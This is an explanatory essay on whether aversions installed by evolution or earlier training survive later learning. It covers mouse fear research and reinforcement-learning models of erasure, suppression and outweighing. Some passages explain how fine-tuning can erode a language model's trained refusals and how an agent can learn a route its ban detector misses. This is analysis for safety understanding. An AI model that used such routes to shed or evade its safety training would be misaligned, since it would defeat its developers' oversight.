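# Do installed aversions survive an agent's own learning?

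## What is an installed aversion, and what would count as its survival?

An aversion is a disposition to avoid a stimulus, a state or an action. Animals have aversions to some dangers that have never harmed them. A laboratory mouse runs for shelter when a dark disc expands overhead, much as a diving bird would look from below, although no bird has ever attacked it. It can also stop running from the disc. *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* (Lenzi, Cossell and colleagues, 2022) reports that mice new to the disc fled on 125 of 132 trials. Mice that had first seen 24 harmless presentations, in which the disc stood out more and more from its background, fled on 6 of 177.

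Experience may have removed the fear in those mice, or the fear may still be there while another part of the brain holds it in check. Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) report evidence for the second possibility in *Overwriting an instinct*. They trained mice in a similar way, then used light to silence a small inhibitory area deep in the brain, and the mice fled again for as long as the silencing lasted. But they point out that silencing that area could make any mouse quicker to flee, so this result doesn't settle the question on its own.

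An installed aversion is one that the agent has before the learning in question begins, whether from evolution or earlier training. The term is relative, so a habit that a language model learns in one round of training, such as declining harmful requests, counts as installed with respect to the next round.

An installed aversion need not be present at birth. Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, tested mice of different ages. At 16 days, a few days after their eyes had opened, 11 of 12 did not run from the disc. The chance of escape was about 18% at 21 days and 66% at 28 days. Mice kept in darkness for a week from day 21 had a 22% chance of escape, compared with 54% for mice kept in the same kind of box with normal lighting. Normal visual experience therefore helps the aversion mature, and the aversion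 is "inborn" only in the sense that the animal needs no experience of the danger itself.

### The outer loop and the agent's own lifetime

Two nested processes shape such an agent. The first, the outer loop, runs before the agent's own learning starts. For a mouse, it is natural selection. For an artificial agent, it is the design of its reward or its pretraining, the long first phase of training on general data. The second, lifetime learning, is how the agent then changes through its own experience, including any further training of a neural network.

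Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put this arrangement into mathematics. They work in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Their outer loop searches for the best reward function to give the agent:

$$r^*_A=\arg\max_{r_A\in R_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{E\sim P(E)}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r_A),E\rangle}\{F(h)\}$$

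An agent $A$ with a candidate reward function $r_A$ learns for a whole lifetime in an environment $E$, producing a history $h$. The fitness function $F(h)$ scores that history; in an animal, the score would be something like its number of offspring. The formula averages this score over the environments the agent might face and selects the reward function with the highest average. The inner search happens within each lifetime, as the agent learns how to obtain the reward in its particular environment.

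The agent pursues only $r$, and what increases $r$ does not always increase $F$. A built-in penalty for pain can raise fitness over many lifetimes and still be a nuisance in a particular one, for example during dental treatment.

Singh and colleagues also propose a division of labour between the loops. In one of their simulations, an agent lives on a small grid with two boxes of food. In every environment the agent must open a closed box to eat, but the boxes stand in different corners from one environment to the next. The reward function can capture the rule about opening boxes, while the agent has to learn where the boxes are. By the same reasoning, a hazard that threatened nearly every generation is a good candidate for an installed aversion, while an animal has to learn within its lifetime whether a particular dark shape overhead is a hawk or a computer screen.

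### The parts of a learning agent

Primary reward is the built-in signal that scores events as good or bad, and the goal of learning is to maximise it. The signal is separate from the event it scores. When an animal gets an electric shock from the cage floor, for example, the signal that marks the shock as bad arises inside the animal.

A value estimate is the agent's learned prediction of future reward from a state or an action. The simulated agent on the grid uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps one estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$ and revises it after every step:

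$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the state the agent has reached. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A place where the agent has met harm therefore gets a low value, and the last term passes that low value back to the steps that lead there. The rule changes $Q$ but not the reward function.

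The policy is the agent's rule, or set of probabilities, for choosing actions in each state. On the grid, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one.

Animals also act through instrumental learning, in which they learn from consequences which actions benefit them. A Pavlovian response, by contrast, is a built-in reaction, such as withdrawal or freezing, that predicted danger triggers whether or not it helps. *Reframing dopamine* describes a situation in which the two conflict. An animal can escape a punishment only by acting soon after a warning signal, but the signal makes it freeze, so it is punished. *Pavlovian impatience* gives a milder human example, in which someone may have learned to decline a drink to be rested tomorrow, but the sight of the glass still prompts a sip.

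Two more terms come from the study of Pavlovian learning. An unconditioned stimulus produces a response without training, as food produces salivation. A conditioned stimulus starts out neutral and comes to produce a response after being paired with an unconditioned stimulus, as a bell does when it has repeatedly come before food. In fear experiments, the unconditioned stimulus is usually a shock and the conditioned stimulus a tone. The expanding disc is an unconditioned stimulus, since mice run from it without any pairing.

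An aversion might be located in the primary reward, a value estimate, the policy, or a reflex that bypasses all three.

### Erased, suppressed or outweighed

Suppose that an agent avoids something whenever

$$gA>B$$

where $A$ is the strength of the aversion at its source and $B$ is what the agent expects to gain by going ahead. The factor $g$, between 0 and 1, is a gate: a learned or computed signal that sets how much influence the aversion has on behaviour. This is a simplification, since a reflex may fire without any weighing of gains. It does show that avoidance can stop in three quite different ways.

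Erasure means that $A$ itself goes to zero. Learning has changed the source of the aversion, so there is no aversion left to return. For example, someone who hated olives as a child learns to like them, eats none for ten years, and still likes them when she tries them again.

In suppression, $A$ stays the same and $g$ falls, so learning blocks the expression of an aversion whose source is intact. *Neuroscientists discover how the brain overcomes fear*, in The Brighter Side of News, quotes Sara Mederos, first author of the mouse study, on an everyday example of overriding an instinct, in which children learn to enjoy fireworks instead of fearing the bangs. If such a child still runs when a car backfires in a quiet street, the child never lost the fear of bangs.

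Outweighing leaves both $A$ and $g$ unchanged, so the aversion counts as much as before, but $B$ has become larger. For example, a cook carries a painfully hot dish all the way to the table because dropping it would leave everyone without dinner.

Suppression and outweighing are both forms of override, which means acting against an aversion that still exists. A learner could also combine override with weakening, for example by reducing an aversion's strength by half and suppressing most of what remains.

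### Four tests of survival

The three outcomes can look identical from outside, so an experimenter needs more than one measurement to tell them apart. In their pure forms, the outcomes lead to different predictions.

| Test | Erasure | Suppression | Outweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the behaviour still occur? | No | No, while the block holds | No, while the larger gain is on offer |
| Does it return when the context changes or time passes? | No | Often | Only if the gain goes away |
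| Does the agent relearn it faster than the first time? | No | Yes | There is nothing to relearn |
| How much reward does it take to buy the aversion off? | None | Little or none, while the block holds | As much as before |

Everyone runs the first test, but it provides the weakest evidence. A mouse that no longer flees from the disc might have lost its fear of everything, or might be unable to run. Lenzi and colleagues checked for this by playing a loud noise to trained mice, which fled on 11 of 12 trials. The baseline can also vary with housing. Untrained mice that lived in a group fled from the disc on only 26 of 45 trials, against 17 of 18 for mice that lived alone in the same kind of pen. An experimenter who changed the housing along with the training could therefore mistake the effect of company for learning.

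Learned fears often pass the second test. After extinction, in which a cue is repeated without its unpleasant outcome, fear can return in a new place (renewal), after a delay (spontaneous recovery), or after a fresh encounter with the outcome alone (reinstatement). *The computational nature of memory modification* notes that these returns contradict classical models of learning, which predict that extinction will erase the association between cue and outcome.

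The return of an extinguished response is good evidence that something survived, but a failure to return is weaker evidence of erasure, because the experimenter may have looked too soon or in the wrong way. *Behavioral and neural bases of extinction learning in Hermissenda* reports that a learned response in a sea slug did not recover within three days, but acknowledges that the memory might still be there and be undetectable. Three days is also short compared with the 7 to 28 days that experimenters waited in *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions* before they retested rats for the return of an extinguished fear.

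Relearning can expose a remnant that the second test misses. *The Role of the Entorhinal Cortex in Extinction* notes that extinguished responses recover very quickly on retraining, which researchers usually take as a sign that the memory was only hard to retrieve. An inborn aversion has no original learning speed to compare with, because the animal never learned it. *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* (Conway, Autore and colleagues, 2025) instead used a comparison stimulus, a disc that darkened without expanding, which mice had never feared. Mice that had stopped reacting to an expanding disc stayed calm in a new room and three weeks later, which looks like erasure. But one session that paired the expanding disc with a shock made them freeze at it again, while the same treatment produced no fear of the darkening disc.

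So a trace of the old fear had survived, but its original source may not have. The mice froze but did not go back to running for shelter, and recordings from the midbrain areas that normally drive the response showed no clear recovery. Fast relearning is evidence that some trace remains, but it doesn't help much in locating that trace.

The fourth test measures the aversion's current influence by the smallest reward that gets the agent to go ahead, which in the inequality above is $B = gA$. Singh and colleagues mention a classic finding that rats will cross an electrified grid to explore unfamiliar space. This looks like outweighing, but a single crossing gives only an upper limit on the smallest sufficient reward. To find that threshold, an experimenter has to vary the shock or the reward until the rat turns back, both before and after the learning. The reward must also be worth the same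 to the rat on both occasions, so if the reward is food, the rat must be equally hungry each time. A threshold of zero is equally consistent with erasure and suppression, which only the second and third tests, or a direct intervention in the brain, can distinguish.

### Three different objects

Much of the evidence on these outcomes comes from mice and rats, but some of the interest in them concerns artificial agents, whose aversions are a different kind of thing.

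A learned fear rests on an association the animal formed during its lifetime, such as one between a tone and a shock. Extinction targets that association by presenting the tone without the shock. It does not change the aversion to shock, which is inborn. The fear of an expanding shadow involves no learned outcome that an experimenter could leave out. It seems to rest on a pathway built during development. *The neural circuits of innate fear* reports reactions within 250 milliseconds, fast enough to suggest a fairly direct route from the eye to the brainstem. Mederos and colleagues think unlearning the two kinds of fear is similar in that the animal learns that a stimulus no longer predicts danger, but they expect the circuits to be distinct.

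A trained disposition in a neural network is even less like an inherited aversion. A language model's refusals depend on numerical weights that training has adjusted, and fine-tuning (further training on new data or a new task) can adjust those same weights by much the same procedure. A mouse that loses its fear of shadows still passes on the genes for it, but a network has no copy of its earlier weights unless its developers saved one.

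The outer loops also differ. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes thinks it plausible that AI developers will use an automated outer search, but only to tune a handful of settings, such as the number of layers, in an algorithm that people designed. Natural selection did not start from a designed algorithm. A finding about how mice respond to shadows can therefore suggest what to look for in a network, but only an experiment on the network can show whether it is there.

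The distinction between erasing an aversion and suppressing it matters in practice for safety training. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and then they or their customers train the same models further for other purposes. If a model stops refusing, the later training may have erased the refusals, in which case developers have to install them again, or only suppressed them, in which case a little retraining may bring them back. Developers cannot tell which has happened by testing refusals alone.

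## How does an aversion's fate depend on where in the agent it is stored?

The same aversion can last forever if it is stored in one part of an agent and vanish after twenty trials if it is stored in another. The differences are easy to calculate in a toy problem where an agent makes the same trip every day and chooses between two routes. The shortcut crosses a hazard and has a true reward of 10, after counting any harm. The long way has a reward of 6, so the agent's initial aversion to the shortcut is a mistake.

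### A low starting estimate

Suppose the outer loop has given the agent a value estimate of -20 for crossing, and that the agent already knows the long way is worth 6. The trip ends on arrival, so no later value enters the Q-learning rule, and each crossing simply moves the estimate part of the way towards 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, each crossing closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The gap starts at 30, so after $n$ crossings the estimate is

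$$Q_n = 10-30(0.9)^n$$

That gives -17 after one crossing, about -0.5 after ten, 5.95 after nineteen and 6.35 after twenty. From the twentieth crossing on, the agent prefers the shortcut. The aversion is erased, or very nearly, since the old estimate remains only as a small and shrinking error. The switch would take three crossings at a learning rate of 0.5 and 201 at a rate of 0.01.

All of this assumes that the agent crosses. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, compares -20 with 6 and never does, so the estimate never moves. The trap doesn't even require a strong aversion. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, describe an agent with two actions, one worth 0.1 and the other worth 1, and starting estimates of zero for both. Whichever action the agent happens to try first rises above zero,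 and a greedy agent then repeats it for ever. (Avoidance that prevents its own correction is also one reason why some animal fears outlast the danger.)

An agent will eventually escape the aversion if it explores. If it picks randomly between the two routes on 5% of trials, it crosses on 2.5% of trials, so twenty crossings take about 800 trials.

Rashid and colleagues propose a more directed remedy, which adds to each estimate a bonus of $C/(N+1)^M$, where $N$ counts how often the agent has tried the action and $C$ and $M$ are settings. With $M=1$ and $C=30$, the agent crosses as soon as the bonus on the familiar route has shrunk enough. But that crossing raises the estimate only to -17 and halves the bonus to 15, so the agent stays away from then on. $C$ has to be about 84 for the bonus to outlast the aversion. The bonus can therefore lead the agent to a first encounter without removing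 a strong installed aversion.

Experience can also erase an aversion that the agent should keep. Suppose the hazard is real but rarely does harm, so that a crossing usually brings a reward of 10 but one time in a thousand brings −10,000. Crossing is then worth about zero on average, and the agent should keep to the long way. But there is a 98% chance that its first twenty crossings all go well, and because its value estimate reflects its own history, the estimate would then be 6.35, exactly as before.

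The arithmetic also assumes a table with a separate entry for each action. In a neural network, training on one input changes the outputs for others. Rashid and colleagues started ten small networks with high outputs everywhere and trained them on a few data points. The outputs at untrained points also moved, by amounts that varied widely between networks. They were studying high starting values, but the same mechanism applies to low ones. A network's estimate of -20 could drift upwards while the agent learns about something else, without a single crossing. This effect is closely related to the forgetting that neural agents show when they learn new tasks.

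### A penalty in the primary reward

The aversion can instead be stored in the reward function, with no low starting estimate and a penalty of $c$ subtracted on every crossing. Crossing is then worth $10-c$ to the agent, and a fully trained agent avoids it whenever $c$ exceeds 4. Experience cannot weaken this aversion, because the penalty is part of the reward the agent learns to predict. With a penalty of 5, an estimate that starts at -20 and one that starts at 100 both end up at 5, below the long way's 6.

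A large enough prize outweighs the penalty immediately. The agent crosses when the prize exceeds $6+c$, so a penalty of 5 no longer deters it once the prize exceeds 11. The agent still loses 5 points on every trip.

The penalty's other weakness is that the agent has to incur it to learn about it. If the agent starts with an estimate of 10 for crossing, its estimate after $n$ crossings is $5+5(0.9)^n$, which first falls below 6 after the sixteenth. An agent could survive sixteen encounters with a nettle patch but not with a cliff edge. A low starting estimate protects the agent on its first trip but fades with use, so a designer who wanted protection both early and late would install both.

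### Shaping, or a penalty that pays itself back

Designers often guide a learner with extra rewards, which is called reward shaping. Careless shaping changes what the agent learns to do. Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cite the example of an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

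Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. They give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and on every move from $s$ to $s'$ they add

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose a designer tries to install the aversion this way, by giving the hazard a potential of -20 and both ends of the trip a potential of zero. Without discounting ($\gamma=1$), the agent loses 20 points when it steps onto the hazard and regains them when it steps off, so its total reward for the crossing is still 10.

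The refund is exact for any route. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaped rewards over a trip of $N$ steps. Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$U_\Phi=U+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

where $U$ is the original total. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for both routes, so it cannot affect the choice between them, and the final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ drops out if it is zero.

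Klassen's slides give the general proof, which needs only the Bellman equation. That equation defines the best achievable value $Q^*$ of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets:

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+F(s,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\right]$$

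This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with $Q^*-\Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. Shaping therefore shifts the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so the order of the actions and the best policy stay the same.

Ng and colleagues also proved conversely that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward function except rescaling can produce a best policy that is suboptimal under the original rewards. A lasting aversion has to change which policy is best, so it must include a penalty that is never offset.

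A designer can create such a penalty by accident. If the trip stopped at the end of the shortcut, and that point kept the potential of -20, the later reward that cancels the penalty would never arrive, and crossing would give a total reward of -10. Grześ gives an example in which the agent can stop in one of two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. For any discount factor above 10/99, the shaped agent wrongly picks the first. Setting the potential to zero wherever a trip ends prevents this.

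Shaping has the same effect as a low starting estimate. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a Q-learner that receives shaping rewards with one that instead has $\Phi(s)$ added to all its starting estimates. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates. In the shortcut problem, the shaped learner's estimate for walking off the hazard starts at 0 and approaches 30 (the prize plus the refund), so after $n$ crossings it is $30-30(0.9)^n$. The unshaped learner's estimate starts at -20 and is $10-30(0.9)^n$ after $n$ crossings, always 20 lower. Because a potential shifts the estimates for all actions in a state equally, any policy that depends only on the differences between them will behave the same in both learners, including greedy choice and the usual kinds of random exploration.

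So repeated crossing wears down both a shaped aversion and a low starting estimate, and the guarantee has the same weakness for both. The theorem concerns the best policy, which the agent may take a very long time to find. Wiewiora notes that when estimates are below their true values, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the problem to first reach a goal, while high starting estimates reduce this to polynomial time in deterministic environments. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) analyzes a task where an agent starts every estimate at zero. It learns in exponential time under the original reward, for which zero is a pessimistic estimate, and in polynomial time under a shaped reward, for which zero is optimistic.

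### A cautious policy and a price for leaving it

An aversion can also sit in the policy itself, as a low probability of crossing. Suppose the old policy crosses once in a thousand trips. Further training raises the reward but charges the agent for moving away from the old policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_a \pi(a)Q(a)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

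The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and $\beta$ sets its price. To find the best policy, hold the probabilities to a total of 1 with a multiplier $\lambda$ and set the derivative for each action to zero, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does:

$$Q(a)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}+1\right)+\lambda=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

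The new policy is the old one reweighted to favour higher reward. Dymetman (2026) recounts in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that control theorists had this formula by the mid-2000s and that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

On the trip, the odds of crossing are the old odds times $e^{4/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$ the multiplier is about 55, which raises the probability of crossing from 0.1% to about 5%. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 makes the multiplier about 2,981 and the probability 75%. At $\beta=0.25$ the agent almost always crosses.

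Crossing becomes more likely than not when its advantage exceeds $\beta\log 999$, or about $6.9\beta$ points. The aversion is therefore worth 6.9 points at $\beta=1$, more than the 4 on offer, but only 3.5 points at $\beta=0.5$. In the inequality $gA>B$, $\beta$ acts as the gate. Because the threshold grows logarithmically, making the old policy a thousand times more cautious, so that it crosses once in a million trips, adds only another $6.9\beta$ points.

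Only a starting probability of exactly zero is safe at every $\beta$, since no multiplier can raise it. Caution also accumulates over a sequence of choices. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the formula for text that a model writes piece by piece, where the $Q$ of each piece includes the penalty for later departures from the old probabilities. If crossing took two separate steps, each with an old probability of 0.001, and turning back still earned a reward of 6, the agent at $\beta=0.5$ would cross on only about 0.3% of trips.

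This arrangement is common in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce answers that score highly with a second model trained on people's preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that without a KL penalty the policy may exploit errors in the second model's scores. The old policy is usually the model before RLHF, so the penalty preserves the dispositions the model already had, good and bad.

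Developers of reasoning models, which learn to work through problems at length, often drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, argues that such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists five projects that did well without the penalty and two that kept it and also reported large gains. Another project, Skywork-OR1, found that the penalty kept its model so close to the old policy that its mathematics scores stopped rising. The penalty may protect what the model does outside the task. In experiments in *APO* (2025), a model trained without it did better on reasoning but consistently worse on general benchmarks.

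Dropping the penalty sets $\beta$ to zero, after which the aversion affects only exploration. An agent that crosses once in a thousand trips will be slow to gather evidence about crossing, much like the agent with a low starting estimate, but every good crossing makes the next one more likely.

An aversion can also erode more subtly when developers keep the KL penalty but update the reference policy it is measured against. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can come to dominate a long training run and stall progress, so its developers periodically replaced the reference policy with a more recent one. Each replacement makes the new crossing rate the baseline. In the shortcut problem at $\beta=1$, a first full round of training raises the crossing probability from 0.1% to 5%, a second round starting from there raises it to 75%, and a third raises it above 99%. Two rounds at $\beta=1$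 have exactly the same effect as one round at $\beta=0.5$. A developer who checked only that each round stayed close to the last would see nothing unusual.

### A separate fear signal

Another possibility is a fear signal that the agent computes apart from its ordinary values and mixes in when it chooses. With weight $\omega$ on fear, the agent scores each route as

$$(1-\omega)\,Q(a)+\omega\,F(a)$$

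where $F$ now stands for the fear value. Let it be -20 for crossing and 0 for the long way, and let the ordinary values be the true 10 and 6. Crossing scores $10-30\omega$ and the long way $6-6\omega$, so the agent crosses once $\omega$ falls below 1/6.

Models of Pavlovian avoidance use mixtures of this kind, and the interesting question is what controls $\omega$. If learning suppresses the aversion by lowering $\omega$ from 0.5 to 0.1, the agent starts crossing while its fear value stays at -20. Anything that raises $\omega$ again, such as an unfamiliar setting, brings back the avoidance at full strength without any new bad experience. Avoidance can't return this way in an agent whose starting estimate has climbed from -20 to 6.35.

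A bigger prize can beat the fear signal too, at a price that depends steeply on the weight. For a prize $P$, the agent crosses when

$$P>6+\frac{20\,\omega}{1-\omega}$$

The prize needed is 11 at $\omega=0.2$, 26 at $\omega=0.5$ and 186 at $\omega=0.9$. At $\omega=1$ no prize is enough, and the agent in effect acts on reflex. The fear value itself may or may not change with learning. If harmless crossings moved it towards zero at a rate of 0.1, then at $\omega=0.5$ the agent would choose to cross after sixteen of them. But something other than the agent's own choice would have to cause those sixteen, because until then it is too frightened to cross.

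### A ban, and the difference between a ban and a penalty

The simplest arrangement is a rule that removes crossing from the agent's options whenever a detector recognises the hazard. The agent then picks the best remaining option, no matter how many points crossing would earn.

Machine learning usually approximates such a rule with a penalty. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that this is the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. A penalty coefficient determines how much performance an agent will give up to reduce violations, but it doesn't specify how much violation is acceptable. For example, a designer might tolerate crossing on at most one trip in ten. If each crossing carries a penalty $c$, an agent that crosses on a share $p$ of its trips earns $6+(4-c)p$ on average. It does best by always crossing if $c$ is below 4 and by never crossing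 if $c$ is above 4. At exactly 4, every share earns the same, so no penalty makes one in ten the unique best share. *Position* proves that the same thing happens with the function $\cos x+c\sin x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, whose lowest point jumps from one end of the range to the other as $c$ passes 1 and is never in between.

They grant that a fixed penalty can be sound when the problem is convex (roughly, it has a single valley) and the designer knows the right coefficient, but deep learning seldom meets either condition. They also object that a penalty can hide a loosened standard, because lowering a coefficient looks like tuning, whereas relaxing a stated limit means changing the number in public. A language model that was supposed to give no unsafe answers may then end up giving a few in exchange for a little more helpfulness.

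Their illustration of an alternative replaces the fixed penalty with a multiplier $\lambda$ that responds to violations. For a limit of one trip in ten, the rule is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(p-0.1)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. If the prize doubles to 20, a fixed penalty of 5 gives way for good. The multiplier keeps climbing for as long as the agent crosses too often, until it passes the new advantage of 14. With $\eta=0.1$ and an agent that crosses on every trip, the climb from 4 to 14 takes a little over 110 updates, so the limit does recover, but only after a long run of violations. The basic rule can also swing back and forth around the limit, and on their own example Ramirez and colleagues needed a damped version to settle on the right answer. They acknowledge as well that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data.

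A true ban avoids these problems with the size of the penalty, but it depends entirely on its detector. Suppose there are ten ways of stepping onto the hazard and the detector recognises nine. An agent that explores will sooner or later try the tenth, find that it earns a reward of 10, and use it on every trip from then on, so the long-run protection is close to zero rather than 90%. The agent has learned a way around the ban without weakening it. If the detector is itself a network that keeps training, learning may also change what it recognises, and the ban itself can then weaken.

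A ban also doesn't change the agent's values. An agent that already rates the shortcut at 10 will keep rating it at 10 during the ban, and will take the shortcut on the first trip after someone lifts the ban. Years of good behaviour under a ban are therefore weak evidence that the agent has an aversion.

An experimenter who cannot inspect an agent's internals can use these differences to narrow down where its aversion is stored. Repeatedly forcing the agent to cross without harm should gradually eliminate avoidance based on a value estimate, but should not weaken a reward penalty. Raising the prize for crossing should make an agent with a reward penalty cross once the prize is large enough, but should have no effect on a ban. Real agents probably store some aversions in several of these places at once, so their avoidance may fade in stages.

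| Where the aversion sits | What wears it down | What outweighs it | What evades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value estimate of -20 | About 20 crossings at a learning rate of 0.1 | A large enough bonus for untried actions | A route onto the hazard that has its own, higher estimate |
| Penalty $c$ in the primary reward | Nothing the agent learns; only a change to the reward function | A prize above $6+c$ | Harm that the reward function does not register |
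| Shaping potential | The same crossings that wear down a starting estimate | The true advantage of crossing, once the agent has learned it | A route that avoids the low-potential states |
| Old policy with a KL penalty | A lower $\beta$, or repeated replacement of the old policy | An advantage above about $6.9\beta$ | Harmful actions that the old policy already took freely |
| Fear signal with weight $\omega$ | A fall in $\omega$ below 1/6, or relearning of the fear value | A prize above $6+20\omega/(1-\omega)$ | A hazard that does not trigger the fear signal |
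| Ban on the action | Nothing, unless training changes the detector | Nothing | Any crossing that the detector misses |

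## Does extinguishing a learned fear erase it?

In the shortcut problem, each safe crossing permanently overwrites part of a low value estimate. The simplest theory of fear learning uses much the same update, so it predicts that a rat can lose a learned fear in the same way.

Charles, Moriarty and colleagues (2025), in *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, ran a typical version of the experiment. They put rats in a small chamber and played a 20-second tone that ended in a two-second foot shock, five times in about 15 minutes. The rats came to freeze at the tone, stopping all movement except breathing. Researchers usually measure a rat's fear by the share of time it spends frozen. Extinction started on a later day. The rats heard the tone 15 times a session without shock, and their freezing declined over four daily sessions.

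The theory is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which dates from 1972. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, give a modern form of it. Every cue $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the animal's expectation of shock, $V$, is the sum of the weights of the cues that are present, but never less than zero. After each trial, every cue that was present changes by the same amount:

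$$V=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_i\Big),\qquad w_i\leftarrow w_i+\lambda\,(y-V)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if a shock came and 0 if it didn't, and $\lambda$ is the learning rate. Suppose the tone is the only cue, its weight has reached 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.3. After $n$ tones without shock, the weight is $0.7^n$, or about 0.03 after ten tones and 0.005 after fifteen. Nothing in the rule records that the weight was ever higher. A rat that learned this way would stay calm on hearing the tone in any room at any later date, and would need as many shocks to relearn the fear as it needed to learn it.

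### Four ways the fear comes back

An extinguished fear can return with time alone. Paskewitz and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Quirk in which rats learned to fear a tone, underwent extinction in the same chamber, and then spent between 0 and 14 days in their home cages. The longer they waited, the more they froze at the tone. Lebron (2004) cites the same experiment as evidence that fear returns to its original level. But Dunsmoor, Niv and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking Extinction*, note that this spontaneous recovery is rarely complete and that the recovered fear quickly extinguishes again. Its typical size in people is hard to state, because although Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 242 studies for *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, nearly all tested some special manipulation, and the reviewers couldn't pool results even for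 the basic effect.

A change of place brings the fear back faster. Charles and colleagues trained rats to fear a tone in one chamber (Context A), then extinguished the fear in another (Context B), which had a different smell, floor and lighting. When the tone first sounded back in Context A, 30 of the 32 rats froze more than they had in Context B. Researchers call this ABA renewal, after the order of the places. The rats might have frozen because they feared Context A itself, so a second experiment tested another 32 rats in Context C, a familiar chamber where they had never received a shock. At the first tone, 29 of them froze more there than in Context B (ABC renewal). The effect faded with more tones. Averaged over five test tones, only 21 of the 32 froze more in Context C than in Context B.

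Half of the rats in each experiment started extinction the day after conditioning, and the other half waited 27 days. As far as Charles and colleagues could tell, both groups lost their fear at about the same rate, and it came back to a similar degree. Old fears might well have extinguished differently, because recalling a month-old fear requires parts of the cortex that recalling a fresh one doesn't.

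Renewal is weaker when the animal learns the fear and undergoes extinction in the same place, then hears the tone somewhere new (AAB renewal). Binette, Totty and Maren (2022), in *Sex differences in the immediate extinction deficit and renewal of extinguished fear*, tested this in 32 rats, using a burst of white noise instead of a tone. In the new chamber the males froze again, mostly on the first two trials, but the females did not. Other evidence shows that females can keep their fear after extinction. Charles and colleagues' first experiment used 32 rats, half of them female, and only two of the 32 failed to show ABA renewal at the first tone, so at least 14 of the 16 females kept some of their fear. The rats in the two studies were of different strains, which might explain why the results differ, but a simpler explanation is that extinction carries over to new places better in females.

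Reinstatement is the return of an extinguished fear after a shock without the tone. *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction* (Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues, 2006) describes evidence from a 1984 experiment that reinstatement is more than general jumpiness. The experiment compared two cues that frightened rats equally little. One had frightened them more before it was partly extinguished, and the other had only ever been weakly trained. Shocks in the chamber where the rats would be tested increased fear of the partly extinguished cue but not of the other, so the partly extinguished cue had a stronger fear behind it than the rats' behaviour had shown. In a later experiment, fear returned without a shock at the time of testing. After visiting a chamber where they had once been shocked, rats feared an extinguished cue in a different chamber two minutes later but not 24 hours later.

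In rapid reacquisition, an animal relearns a fear faster than it first learned it. In *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear*, Lattal gave rats shocks in a chamber without a tone, so they came to fear the chamber itself. The rats then spent either 2 or 12 extinction sessions there without shock. After one more mild shock, they froze more in tests one and four days later than rats given that shock as their first. The number of extinction sessions made no difference.

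Part of the fast relearning in this test came from a general sensitivity to shock. In another of Lattal's experiments, some rats had learned and lost their fear in a different chamber. After the new shock, they also froze more than rats with no earlier fear training, though less than rats that had done both in the test chamber. Other experimenters have found that relearning after very long extinction can be slower than the original learning, which the simple rule doesn't predict either.

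### One tone with two meanings

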